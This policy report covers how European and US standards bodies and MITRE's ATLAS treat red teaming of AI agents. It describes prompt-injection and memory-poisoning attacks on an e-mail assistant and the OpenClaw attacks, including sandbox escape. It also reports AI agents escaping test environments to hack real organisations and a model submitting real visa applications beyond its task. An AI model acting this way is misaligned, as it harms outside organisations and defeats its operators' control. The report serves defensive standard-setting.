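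Like Singapore's ISO and IEC proposal, the standard sets no minimum number of attempts, although that number can determine whether testers discover an attack. If an attack works once in every 100 attempts on average, testers have about a 5% chance of discovering it in five attempts and are almost certain to discover it in 5,000.

The standard also does not set a pass mark. It allows for some remaining risk and lets operators choose their controls partly according to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". If 3% of the malicious e-mails in a test succeed, the operator can decide whether that is acceptable.

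Some of this freedom is reasonable in a standard that covers everything from fraud detection to chatbots. But the standard is also weak on reporting, because it only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators and does not specify what those findings should include.

### Do ETSI's companion documents fill the gaps?

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), technical report TR 104 128, is the most useful companion to the standard. It is based on the British implementation guide and goes through the provisions one by one, with suggestions for four hypothetical systems: a chatbot application, a fraud detector, a large language model platform and an openly available model from a small organisation.

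The chatbot is most like the office assistant. It helps with hiring and accepts PDF files, so an applicant could hide instructions in a CV. The guide recommends testing for this, adding it to the yearly penetration test and hiring accredited outside testers. It also recommends checking the chatbot against a list of common weaknesses in language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. When the organisation changes the underlying model, it should run automated tests to check that the safeguards still work.

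For the fraud detector, the guide suggests testing with evasion attacks, such as made-up transactions that the model might classify as genuine. For the two language model examples, it again recommends red teaming. The large platform should hire outside red teams, while the small organisation can do some light testing itself and invite volunteers to help.

The guide therefore helps a great deal in deciding which attacks to try, but it doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark. It is optional, and companies can meet the standard in other ways.

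The guide refers readers to ETSI's *Security Testing of AI*, a technical report from July 2024, for more on methods. Another report, TR 103 910, offers ways to measure the security and robustness of machine learning systems, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. These measures could make results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

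ETSI has also begun to address repeated testing. In January 2026 it announced TS 104 008, a method for automatically and continuously checking whether a changing AI system still meets its requirements. ETSI (2026) argued that occasional audits are no longer enough for systems that companies keep updating and retraining. The method could help with the weak provision on updates, but it needs definite criteria, and EN 304 223 sets no threshold for resisting attacks.

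A planned report on generative AI, TR 104 159, may contain firmer instructions. ETSI (2026) promised "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary, but the announced topics are mainly deepfakes, false information, confidentiality and copyright. Of these, only confidentiality is close to the office assistant's problem.

TS 104 216, which covers how to assess whether a system conforms to EN 304 223, would be the best place to set the number of attempts and the pass mark. The introduction to EN 304 223 refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described TS 104 216 as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since.

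## What did the United States ask about securing AI agents, and what came of the answers?

On 8 January 2026 CAISI, the part of NIST that is now CAISSI, published a request for information (RFI) on the security of AI agents, and anyone could reply until 9 March. In an RFI, the government asks the public questions before it drafts any rule or guideline. The British government instead asked the public to comment on a text it had already written.

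The effect of the answers is harder to trace than in the British case, where a reader can compare the draft with the final Code and see which provisions changed. An RFI has no draft, so a reader can only compare the answers with what the government published later and ask whether it would have written the same thing without them.

### What CAISI wanted to know

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools to act with. Such systems share many weaknesses with other software, such as faulty login checks. CAISI set these aside and asked about the risks that come from having a model inside, which it divided into three classes:

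- attacks on the model during training or use, including data poisoning and agent hijacking
- backdoors that someone has placed in the model on purpose
- harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with

The third class is unusual for a security document because it can arise without an attacker. CAISI's examples were models that pursue the wrong objectives and "specification gaming", in which a model follows its instructions literally but in a way its owner did not want. For example, an AI office assistant told to clear the inbox by noon might delete the unread mail.

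CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The office assistant qualifies if it can send replies or delete messages, but a version that only summarises mail probably does not. CAISI excluded chatbots that do not act on their own and systems that only look up documents to answer questions. It also excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST had already covered in a separate draft guideline. Excluding misuse kept the two meanings of "AI security" separate, which makes the answers easier to use.

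The request contains 24 lettered questions in five groups. CAISI asked people with little time to answer nine of them first, and the table shows which groups those nine fall in. The table's last column comes from *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of the comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The review lists 72 filings and, for all but one, the questions each addressed. The totals are approximate because the review gives only the main questions for some filings.

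| Group | Questions to answer first | Filings that addressed the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | (a) Which threats set agents apart from traditional software? (d) How have the threats changed, and how will they change? | 63 |
| 2. Security practices | (a) Which controls could help, and how mature are they? (e) Which existing cybersecurity guidelines are most relevant? | 64 |
| 3. Assessing security | (a) How can developers find threats during development? (b) How can someone assess a particular agent? | 52 |
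| 4. The places where agents act | (a) How can operators limit an agent's access? (b) How can they change the environment or undo unwanted actions? (d) How can they monitor it? | 55 |
| 5. Other matters, such as research and policy | None | 58 |

Group 3, the one closest to testing, received the fewest answers. Even in that group, CAISI did not mention red teaming by name or ask how many attacks a tester should try and what success rate would be acceptable. The European Standard does not give either number.

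### How the questions shaped the answers

The ranking affected which questions respondents answered. At least 14 filings answered all nine preferred questions, and the software company Docusign answered only those nine.

Questions outside the nine received less attention. In question 3(c), CAISI asked what information a model's developer should give to companies that build agents with it. Only ten filings list that question by its letter, compared with 24 for question 3(b). This was a pity, because a company that builds on a bought model depends heavily on what the developer tells it, and more answers could have given CAISI ideas for improving on the European Standard's weak provision on sharing test findings.

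The wording of the questions also mattered. In question 1(a), CAISI asked about the "unique" threats to agents, so anyone who believed that agents mostly face the same threats as other software had to dispute the premise. In question 1(c), it asked how far security threats were holding back the use of agents. The background section already gave agent hijacking as an example of an attack. The main findings followed the same lines, so the agreement among commenters is somewhat less impressive than it looks. But CAISI also invited disagreement with its own documents by asking where existing cybersecurity practices might not suit agents.

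CAISI asked for concrete examples and case studies but warned that it would post all relevant comments without redaction, so a company had little reason to describe an attack that had worked against its own product.

### Who answered and what they said

Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive comments. Docket numbers for the filings run past 500, so people probably also sent several hundred shorter or less relevant ones. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft replied, as did security companies, banks, trade associations, universities and a few public bodies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies warned about backdoor triggers in documents that agencies receive. The list of 72 leaves out at least one respondent, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from advanced AI, for which Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response*.

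CAISI published its own analysis of the responses in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage people from adopting agents. They also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give guidance on putting security into practice, help organisations share information and promote standards.

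The finding about adoption deserves some caution. Only nine of the listed filings mention question 1(c) by its letter, although others may have answered it as part of the whole group of questions. Many commenters sell agents or products that secure them, so they had a commercial interest in saying that better security would bring more customers.

The most common position in the Technology Policy Institute's review was that NIST should add to its existing documents rather than build a separate framework for agents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, took this view. NIST could do this with a control overlay, which is a set of security controls selected from a general catalogue and adapted to one kind of system or use. An overlay for the office assistant might explain how NIST's general rule that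 users should have only the access they need applies to software that reads a mailbox. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that industry groups wanted NIST to map new guidance to its existing publications and to publish reference implementations, which are working examples that others can copy.

Others put more weight on what has changed. Mackoul (2026) wrote in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, for the Computing Community Consortium, that securing agents differs fundamentally from past cybersecurity problems in many ways. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued in *Agent Security RFI* that organisations must now trust a system's judgment as well as its execution. It expected that without mature frameworks, adoption would either stall or continue "unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction".

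These views are compatible, because an organisation can keep the rule about minimum access and still need new advice on applying it to software that chooses its own next step. Extending old documents also suits large companies that already follow them. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud provider.

Wallsten and Oh Lam describe a consensus among commenters that agent hijacking is the leading threat. Commenters also doubted that developers could solve it by training models to refuse malicious instructions. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. The review does not specify whether this figure counts attempts or tasks, which makes it hard to compare with other results, but even a much lower rate would worry a company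 whose AI assistant reads email from strangers.

Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, therefore wanted at least one "deterministic" safeguard outside the model, meaning a fixed rule that gives the same result every time. Even if the malicious e-mail persuaded the model, for example, the office's mail server could refuse to send any attachment outside the company until an employee approved it.

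This is good advice, and it makes testing easier because an engineer can check a fixed rule much like any other software. But red teaming is still needed, because an attacker who cannot get the contracts out might instead persuade the assistant to put a false bank account number in a summary, which the rule about attachments would not stop. Testers would have to attack the whole assistant with the rule in place.

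Commenters most often recommended controls that limit the damage when an attack succeeds, including giving an agent as little access as possible, isolating it from other systems and monitoring it while it runs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, was unusually specific in recommending that agents run in virtual machines, which each have their own operating system, rather than in containers, which share the core of the host computer's system. Splunk, Partnership on AI and CSET warned that standards for recording what agents do are still immature. Docusign wanted human approval for important actions and gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint.

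Many companies also wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, and several recommended their own technology for this. Wallsten and Oh Lam argued that the company whose design NIST chose could gain a lasting advantage.

### What they said about testing

The organisations that might have been expected to say most about testing differed in how they treated group 3. OpenAI answered both of the group's priority questions, while Anthropic's list contains no question from the group. Google wrote mainly about threats and practices, and SC 42's Japanese national body wrote mainly about assessment.

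The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Institute for Assured Autonomy filed a joint response that answered seven of the nine preferred questions. Within group 3, they singled out question 3(b), on how to assess a particular agent. That question rests on the sensible assumption that not every threat applies to every system. For example, an office assistant that cannot open web pages needs testing with malicious e-mails but not with malicious web pages.

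The lists of questions can miss requests about assessment. Google concentrated on other groups of questions in its filing, but it also asked for benchmarks made specifically for agents.

Researchers at Princeton University asked for standard ways to evaluate reliability. They argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work correctly between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and that today's agents fall short. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%.

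However, these figures cannot replace a security test. They measure average reliability on ordinary work, whereas an attacker looks for one case that fails and repeats it. An assistant could handle 99,999 of 100,000 normal messages correctly and still obey the same malicious e-mail every time it arrived.

Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI weaknesses, like the one that gives each known software flaw a number. They also asked for an extension of ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attack techniques against AI. The database would help red teams reuse each other's findings. It would be harder to maintain than the software version, because attacks on language models work less consistently than software exploits do.

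Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. American law and NIST's incident guidance, SP 800-61, define an incident partly as something that endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority". If an office gives its assistant permission to send files, and the assistant sends the wrong ones to a customer, it is unclear whether anyone acted without authority. Testers also need an agreed definition before they can count incidents.

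### What the government published next

In mid-October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It centres on a new term, the "control incident", which is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A "near-miss" is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

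*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows what the agencies had in mind. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the real site.

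The agencies recommend that organisations use both people and AI systems to red-team their own safeguards before relying on those safeguards. They advise using AI systems for this only where an action outside the task could not harm critical systems. They also recommend that organisations partner with independent auditors and evaluators. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called the agencies' text the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments for AI models.

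The second text is SP 2400-102, the November 2026 draft of NIST's attack catalogue, which has a new index of attacks on agents. Two of its five authors work at NIST, and the others work at Northeastern University, the audio AI company ElevenLabs and UK AISI.

Both texts resemble the comments in several ways. But most of the resemblances have at least one other plausible explanation.

| What the government published | Similar request in the comments | Another possible source |
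|---|---|---|
| A separate definition of a control incident (October) | Anthropic and Microsoft said that existing definitions do not fit | CAISI's own third class of risk, from January |
| References throughout to existing NIST guidance (October) | Extend existing frameworks | The RFI had already pointed to NIST's existing documents |
| Strict limits on agents' access and network use (October) | Put safeguards outside the model | Agents' escapes from test environments in summer 2026 |
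| Practices for notifying the government and sharing information (October) | Help organisations share information | White House demands that developers disclose incidents |
| A separate index of attacks on agents (November) | Treat agent hijacking as the leading threat | The 2025 catalogue and later research |

### Did the comments shape the October practices?

The closest match is the definition of a control incident. In a footnote, the agencies compare it with the definition in SP 800-61 and explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. This distinction is very close to the problem that Anthropic and Microsoft had described in March. The agencies added a second definition and left the old one unchanged, though those companies might have hoped for a rewrite.

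They do not present the idea as a response to the comments. Their introduction credits existing cybersecurity practices, including SP 800-61, and does not mention the RFI or its respondents. NSA (2026) cited the growing use of AI and the challenges of control incidents as its reasons for the guidance.

Before it received any comments, CAISI had also asked about models that misbehave without being tampered with. The term "control incident" essentially names and defines that third class of risk. CAISI may have learned from the comments that existing definitions were a practical obstacle, but it already knew about the risk.

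NIST also received advice on incidents at a workshop on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the AI Action Plan, a federal directive of July 2025, prompted this work. Participants discussed both attacks on AI systems and harm from unintended actions. NIST's resulting plans include updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. The October practices are one such resource. Some organisations may have made the same argument in writing in March and in person in May, which would make it impossible to separate the effects of the two.

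The incidents of summer 2026 are a stronger rival explanation. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have happened. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had answered the RFI in March.

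The pressure to respond was considerable. In August, Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in the developers' security and the government's oversight. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, a White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately.

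The October disclosures probably came too late to be the main cause. Hoefer dates the practices to only days after the task force's demand, and three agencies could hardly have written and approved ten practices in that time. The summer incidents are a much more plausible main cause.

The summer's escapes also explain parts of the October practices that the comments do not. CAISI had asked how to detect security incidents after deployment, and most of the recommendations in the Technology Policy Institute's review concern agents used in companies. But the October practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, which is where the escapes happened. CyberScoop noted that experts had found both technical controls and outside monitoring lacking in those test environments, and the agencies recommend both. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently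 find and exploit weaknesses, which seems to draw on what happened that summer.

The agencies' treatment of hijacking is further evidence that the comments did not play a large role. If a malicious e-mail makes the office assistant forward a contract, the agencies call the action "instructed" because an attacker directed it, and they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Hijacking, the commenters' leading threat, is therefore outside the central definition. If the assistant forwarded the contract on its own initiative, against its operator's limits, that could be a control incident.

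Some of the agreement on safeguards may also be coincidental. Commenters did not want to rely on a model's own refusals, and the agencies warned against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The ideas are similar, but the agencies' warning had a more recent source. Earlier in October, Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told Congress that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring.

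The summer incidents therefore best explain the October text's timing and its focus on test environments. The comments may have made a smaller but useful contribution by helping to define a control incident. The agencies would very probably have published something similar without the RFI.

### Did they shape the new attack catalogue?

The November draft's focus on agents matches the commenters' priorities much more closely than the October practices do. The summer incidents don't explain the draft well, because in a control incident the agent itself causes the problem, while the draft's catalogue is about people who attack AI systems.

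But NIST was already working on agent security before the RFI. The March 2025 edition of the catalogue covered agent hijacking, and CAISI's staff had run their own hijacking experiments. The RFI cited both. By late 2026, researchers had published much more on attacks against agents. A new edition would probably have covered agents even if nobody had answered CAISI's questions.

When NIST announced the draft, it credited a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, but did not mention the RFI. Some of those experts may have worked for organisations that responded to the RFI, but NIST did not name them, and talking to experts is different from using responses to a public consultation.

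The one direct link between the comments and the catalogue is Maia Hamin of NIST, who helped write the official summary of the responses and is one of the draft's five authors, according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues. Her role in both makes it likely that the comments had some influence, especially on which attacks on agents seemed most urgent, but it does not show that any particular entry came from a comment.

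The two texts also leave some requests unmet. Google and others wanted a shared way to compare agents, but neither text is a benchmark. A catalogue can help people design one by giving each attack an agreed name, so that two laboratories can tell whether they have tested the same thing. The designers would still have to write the malicious e-mails and set how many the assistant may obey before it fails.

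The current consultation on the draft should be easier to judge, because commenters now have a text to criticise and anyone will be able to compare it with the final edition. NIST could make this easier still by publishing a list of the changes and the comments that led to them.

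## What have MITRE and other federally funded centres contributed to red teaming?

MITRE's best-known contribution to AI red teaming is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), the catalogue that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted extended. ATLAS follows the steps of an attack, so a red team can turn it into a plan more easily than NIST's catalogue, which sorts attacks by the type of system and the attacker's goals. MITRE has also advised the government on AI standards and testing since 2019, with mixed results.

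### How ATLAS is organised

As MITRE (2023) explained, ATLAS follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems. It has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into the system.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques divide into sub-techniques.
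- A mitigation is a safeguard against one or more techniques.
- A case study describes a real attack or a demonstration as a series of techniques.

Suppose a stranger's e-mail makes the office's AI assistant send out a contract. The tactic is exfiltration, or stealing data. The technique is "exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation", in which the attacker gets an agent to send the data out with its own tools. One mitigation is to require an employee to approve every outgoing file.

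Attackers of AI systems have changed their methods much more than their goals. The July 2026 release of the catalogue's data, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), contains 16 tactics, which are the goals attackers pursue. Fourteen link to a matching tactic in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI: getting access to a model, and preparing an attack on one, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

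Each technique has a number, a list of the kinds of AI it applies to and a "maturity" level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack.

ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The latest full counts are for November 2025, when Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security company's guide, gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS*, a personal website's copy of the May 2026 release, counts 101 techniques. That figure almost certainly excludes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques already totalled 140 in November.

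Much of this growth comes from MITRE's decision to describe attacks on agents in more detail, so it does not mean that attackers invented dozens of new methods in a few months.

### How an attack gets into the catalogue

MITRE released the first version of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in autumn 2020 with help from Microsoft and other companies. It drew on attacks that companies had chosen to report. According to MITRE (2021), Microsoft, Bosch, Airbus and Ant Financial Group then used the catalogue to test their own systems and sent back the results as new case studies. This kept ATLAS based on real systems, but companies could leave out anything that embarrassed them.

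Anyone can now propose a technique, mitigation or case study to ATLAS. The ATLAS website automatically checks uploaded case studies against a fixed format, according to the project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*. This catches missing or badly formed entries, but a person has to judge whether the attack worked.

ATLAS accepts weaker evidence than its parent framework, ATT&CK. MITRE's *Contribute*, the guidance for ATT&CK, excludes laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have done. ATLAS accepts both and labels them. Under ATT&CK's rule, ATLAS would have had to leave out Morris II, a worm that researchers designed to spread between AI e-mail assistants. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who presented it as an exercise rather than a real incident, explain that the worm makes an assistant leak personal data and copy the malicious instruction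 into its automatic replies, without anyone clicking on anything. A company with an AI office assistant would want to test for this before criminals tried it, so the looser rule is better for a young field.

Companies that want to avoid publicity can instead report AI incidents through a website MITRE opened in September 2024, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced. Contributors sign a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps their reports in a protected database and can share anonymous versions with a trusted group. This gives companies much more reason to describe attacks on their own products than they had when responding to CAISI's request for information, where comments were public and unredacted.

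### From the catalogue to a test plan

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, shows how ATLAS entries fit together. MITRE (2026) examined four cases from late January and early February. In one, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid an instruction in a web page. When the agent read the page, it ran a script without asking its user. The script planted instructions for the agent to read later, so an attacker could keep sending it commands. In ATLAS terms, the attack starts with indirect prompt injection, then uses the agent's tools and achieves persistence (continued access after the first intrusion).

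A red team could adapt this to the office assistant by following the four steps MITRE (2024) recommended to NIST: analyse the target, formulate the attack, execute it and assess the effect.

In the analysis, the testers find out which model the assistant uses, where an outsider can reach it and whether an employee approves its actions. They then choose an objective, set limits and decide how to measure success. Their plan might contain these four tests:

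| Tactic | Technique | Maturity | What the testers try | Safeguard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Indirect prompt injection | Demonstrated | Send an e-mail with a planted instruction and see whether the assistant follows it | Limits on using tools after reading untrusted text |
| Persistence | Poisoning an agent's memory | Demonstrated | See whether the instruction still affects the assistant the next day | Protection of the assistant's memory |
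| Exfiltration | Sending data out with the agent's tools | Realized | Get the assistant to send a fake contract to the testers | An employee's approval |
| Impact | Destroying data with the agent's tools | Demonstrated | Get the assistant to delete a harmless message | An employee's approval and narrower permissions |

The testers would run the plan on a copy of the mailbox and record each step separately. Suppose they send 200 e-mails and the assistant tries to forward the contract in 40 cases, but employees refuse to approve 30 of them. Counting each e-mail as one attempt, the attack success rate is 20% for hijacking and 5% for stealing the contract. The company would learn that the approval step helps but still lets through a quarter of the forwarding requests that reach it.

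MITRE recommends that red teams work with the system's builders and defenders in repeated rounds, and that they share their assumptions and measurements with outsiders. But MITRE's ATLAS, like the European Standard, does not set a number of attempts or a pass mark.

ATLAS is also a poor guide to which attacks are most likely. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) wrote that the team had identified the "chokepoint" techniques attackers rely on, but all four OpenClaw cases came from security researchers, so the most frequent techniques may be the ones researchers like to look for. MITRE also used maturity as a rough measure of likelihood, although a technique can count as "realized" after a single real attack. It was still looking for a mitigation for three techniques, including changing an agent's own settings.

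### What the Secure AI project added

Much of the recent work on ATLAS comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. The centre's members are non-governmental, so ATLAS depends on companies as well as on MITRE, which runs federally funded centres. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens, for their help with the latest phase.

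That phase ended with the April 2026 update. It produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, many of them about agents and language models. Users can now filter techniques by maturity. MITRE also moved from occasional to monthly updates and created a faster process for investigating major incidents, with the OpenClaw report as its first result. Monthly updates are an advantage over formal standards. The European Standard, for example, still cites a 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue.

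The most useful part for red teams may be the work on threat emulation, which means reproducing a known attack so that defenders can see how their system responds. MITRE had already begun this in early 2023, when it added attacks on AI to Caldera, its tool for automating such exercises. Secure AI wrote guidance and a structure for "playbooks", which are sets of instructions that a computer can run. The first scenarios included prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Testers can swap in different models, so a company could rerun the same attack whenever it changed the model behind its chatbot.

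In May 2026 this was still an early version. Cunningham and Dotter said MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, and that the work would continue in the project's next phase. They did not report how often the attacks succeeded or whether the playbooks found weaknesses that other tests had missed. Like a benchmark, a fixed playbook can only repeat attacks that somebody has already thought of.

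### What MITRE asked the government to do

In its answer to a NIST request for information, MITRE (2019) recommended agreeing on terminology first, then building a common framework for risks, and only then writing standards. It also argued that the government should not try to develop AI standards alone, because most of the expertise was in private companies. MITRE was well placed to give this advice, since its staff were already helping to write NIST's 2019 draft on terms.

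Two years later, MITRE asked NIST to cover malicious attacks in its planned risk management framework and to consider ATLAS. In its February 2024 response, which contains the four-step method, MITRE proposed a strategy modelled on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing computer security risks, and asked for guidelines on reporting AI incidents.

MITRE went much further in July 2024. *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* recommended that the next presidential administration require independent red teaming of high-risk AI systems before federal agencies bought them and while they were in use. NIST and other agencies would write standards that made red teaming compulsory for the government and relevant contractors. MITRE also wanted agencies to publish red-team reports where appropriate, and proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC)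 through which companies and the government could exchange warnings.

| What MITRE asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Terminology, then a framework, then standards (2019) | NIST broadly followed this order, from its 2019 draft on terms to the zero drafts |
| A strategy modelled on the Cybersecurity Framework (February 2024) | Partly adopted: NIST is drafting a "Cyber AI Profile", which applies the existing framework to AI |
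| Guidelines on reporting incidents (February 2024) | Partly adopted in the voluntary practices of October 2026 |
| Compulsory independent red teaming before federal purchases (July 2024) | Apparently not adopted as a general rule; the October 2026 practices only recommend independent evaluators |
| Standards that make red teaming compulsory (July 2024) | Not adopted by NIST, whose AI guidance is voluntary |
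| An AI-ISAC (July 2024) | The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one, led by the Department of Homeland Security |

It is hard to say how much of this MITRE caused. Defining terms before writing standards is an obvious order, and the summer's incidents explain the October practices better than advice from two years earlier. MITRE is more closely linked to the Cyber AI Profile. Julie Snyder of MITRE presented the overview of the preliminary draft at a workshop in January 2026, according to the agenda from NIST (2026). MITRE probably influences NIST more through staff who work on the documents than through formal letters.

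The request for compulsory red teaming was the most ambitious and the least successful. The strongest argument for it was independence, because a developer's own testers may be under pressure to find little. But nobody had agreed on what an adequate exercise involved, which is partly why the British government dropped even a recommendation of red teaming from its code. Without an agreed definition, a supplier could meet the requirement by hiring an outside firm for two days to send 50 prompts.

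MITRE knew about this problem. It proposed that agencies first survey existing skills and announce the coming rules, with common methods and standards to follow during the first year. It had also told NIST in February that red teaming cannot reveal every risk. But a year was optimistic, given that the ISO and IEC specification on red teaming will take almost three years if it meets its target.

MITRE suggested ATLAS as a possible common method, which would have given its own catalogue a role in federal purchasing.

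### Software testing or cyber red teaming?

Anyone setting requirements for AI red teaming first needs to decide what kind of activity it is. Spring and Bawa of CISA place it within TEVV, the established set of checks on software. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) instead call it a specialised form of cyber red teaming, in which testers imitate the people who break into computer networks. Six of the paper's seven authors are at Carnegie Mellon University, including three at its Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that the Defense Department funds.

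One practical advantage of CISA's approach is that an organisation does not need to run two separate testing processes. Spring and Bawa also point out that tiny changes in input can cause serious failures in ordinary software. In 2021, for example, researchers found a flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control of a machine by changing a byte or so of network traffic. CISA's view also already has some basis in formal standards, because NIST's guidance on trustworthy systems uses the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to define testing, and the ISO and IEC red-teaming specification builds on the same series.

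Software testing is good at making results repeatable and showing whether a change has made a system worse. But it usually starts from what the system is supposed to do. A tester with a list of the office assistant's functions might check its summaries and permission requests for weeks without considering what a thief would want from the mailbox.

Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it contains AI. A thief might trick an employee into revealing a password and never touch the model. The paper therefore recommends that testers define a realistic attacker, including that attacker's goals and resources, before they choose an attack.

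One of the OpenClaw cases supports this. A researcher built a malicious link that exploited an old kind of web flaw to change the agent's settings and turn off user confirmation. The attack could then escape the agent's restricted environment and run commands on the computer itself. Someone who tested only the model would have missed the web flaw, and an ordinary web tester might not have realised how much damage the agent could do.

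The paper's main evidence is a review of 99 published papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system or agreeing on the rules beforehand. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. The gap may be smaller in practice, because security firms rarely publish their work for clients and researchers writing about an attack on a model have little reason to describe a network scan.

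Cyber red teaming also offers a way to handle flaws that nobody can fully repair. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have spent over a decade studying altered images that fool AI systems and have made little progress against them. They compare this with Spectre, a family of processor flaws that engineers can limit but not remove in general. They suggest recording such a weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate case.

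In July 2024, according to Liaghati and Baker, MITRE added an entry to its public list of software weaknesses for failing to check the output of generative AI, as well as an example of prompt injection. These additions go some way towards the database of AI weaknesses that Lockheed Martin later requested.

Some researchers reject both comparisons. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They argue that AI is different in kind and that old structures could hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure, so splitting the work by component leaves gaps. Their argument is convincing for the office assistant, where the danger comes from connecting a model to a mailbox, but less so for harms such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mental health, which may involve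 no intruder. Sinha and colleagues accept that red teams would need psychologists and other specialists for these harms.

The September 2025 paper also states that misaligned systems, which act against their developers' intentions, seemed to pose very little risk at the time. The escapes from test environments in summer 2026 have made that judgement out of date. The paper does say that the concern might grow as agents became more capable, and it compares such a system to a disloyal employee, which is a better model for these cases than an outside hacker.

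A cyber red team may stop once it has found one way to steal the contract, which shows that the theft is possible but not how often it would work. Software testers can repeat the attack hundreds of times and run it again after every update, but someone has to discover it first. A sensible standard would require both kinds of testing and have the red team hand over its successful attacks for use in regular tests.

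The paper appeared too late to shape the European Standard, whose testing provisions were settled in January 2025, but the ISO and IEC working group still has time to use it. Its most practical suggestion is that the testers and the system's owner agree in writing on the scope, the attacker to imitate, the testers' legal protection and who will report any flaws. These terms would fit easily into a specification on how to plan a red-team exercise.

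## How do government institutes test whether AI agents can be hijacked?

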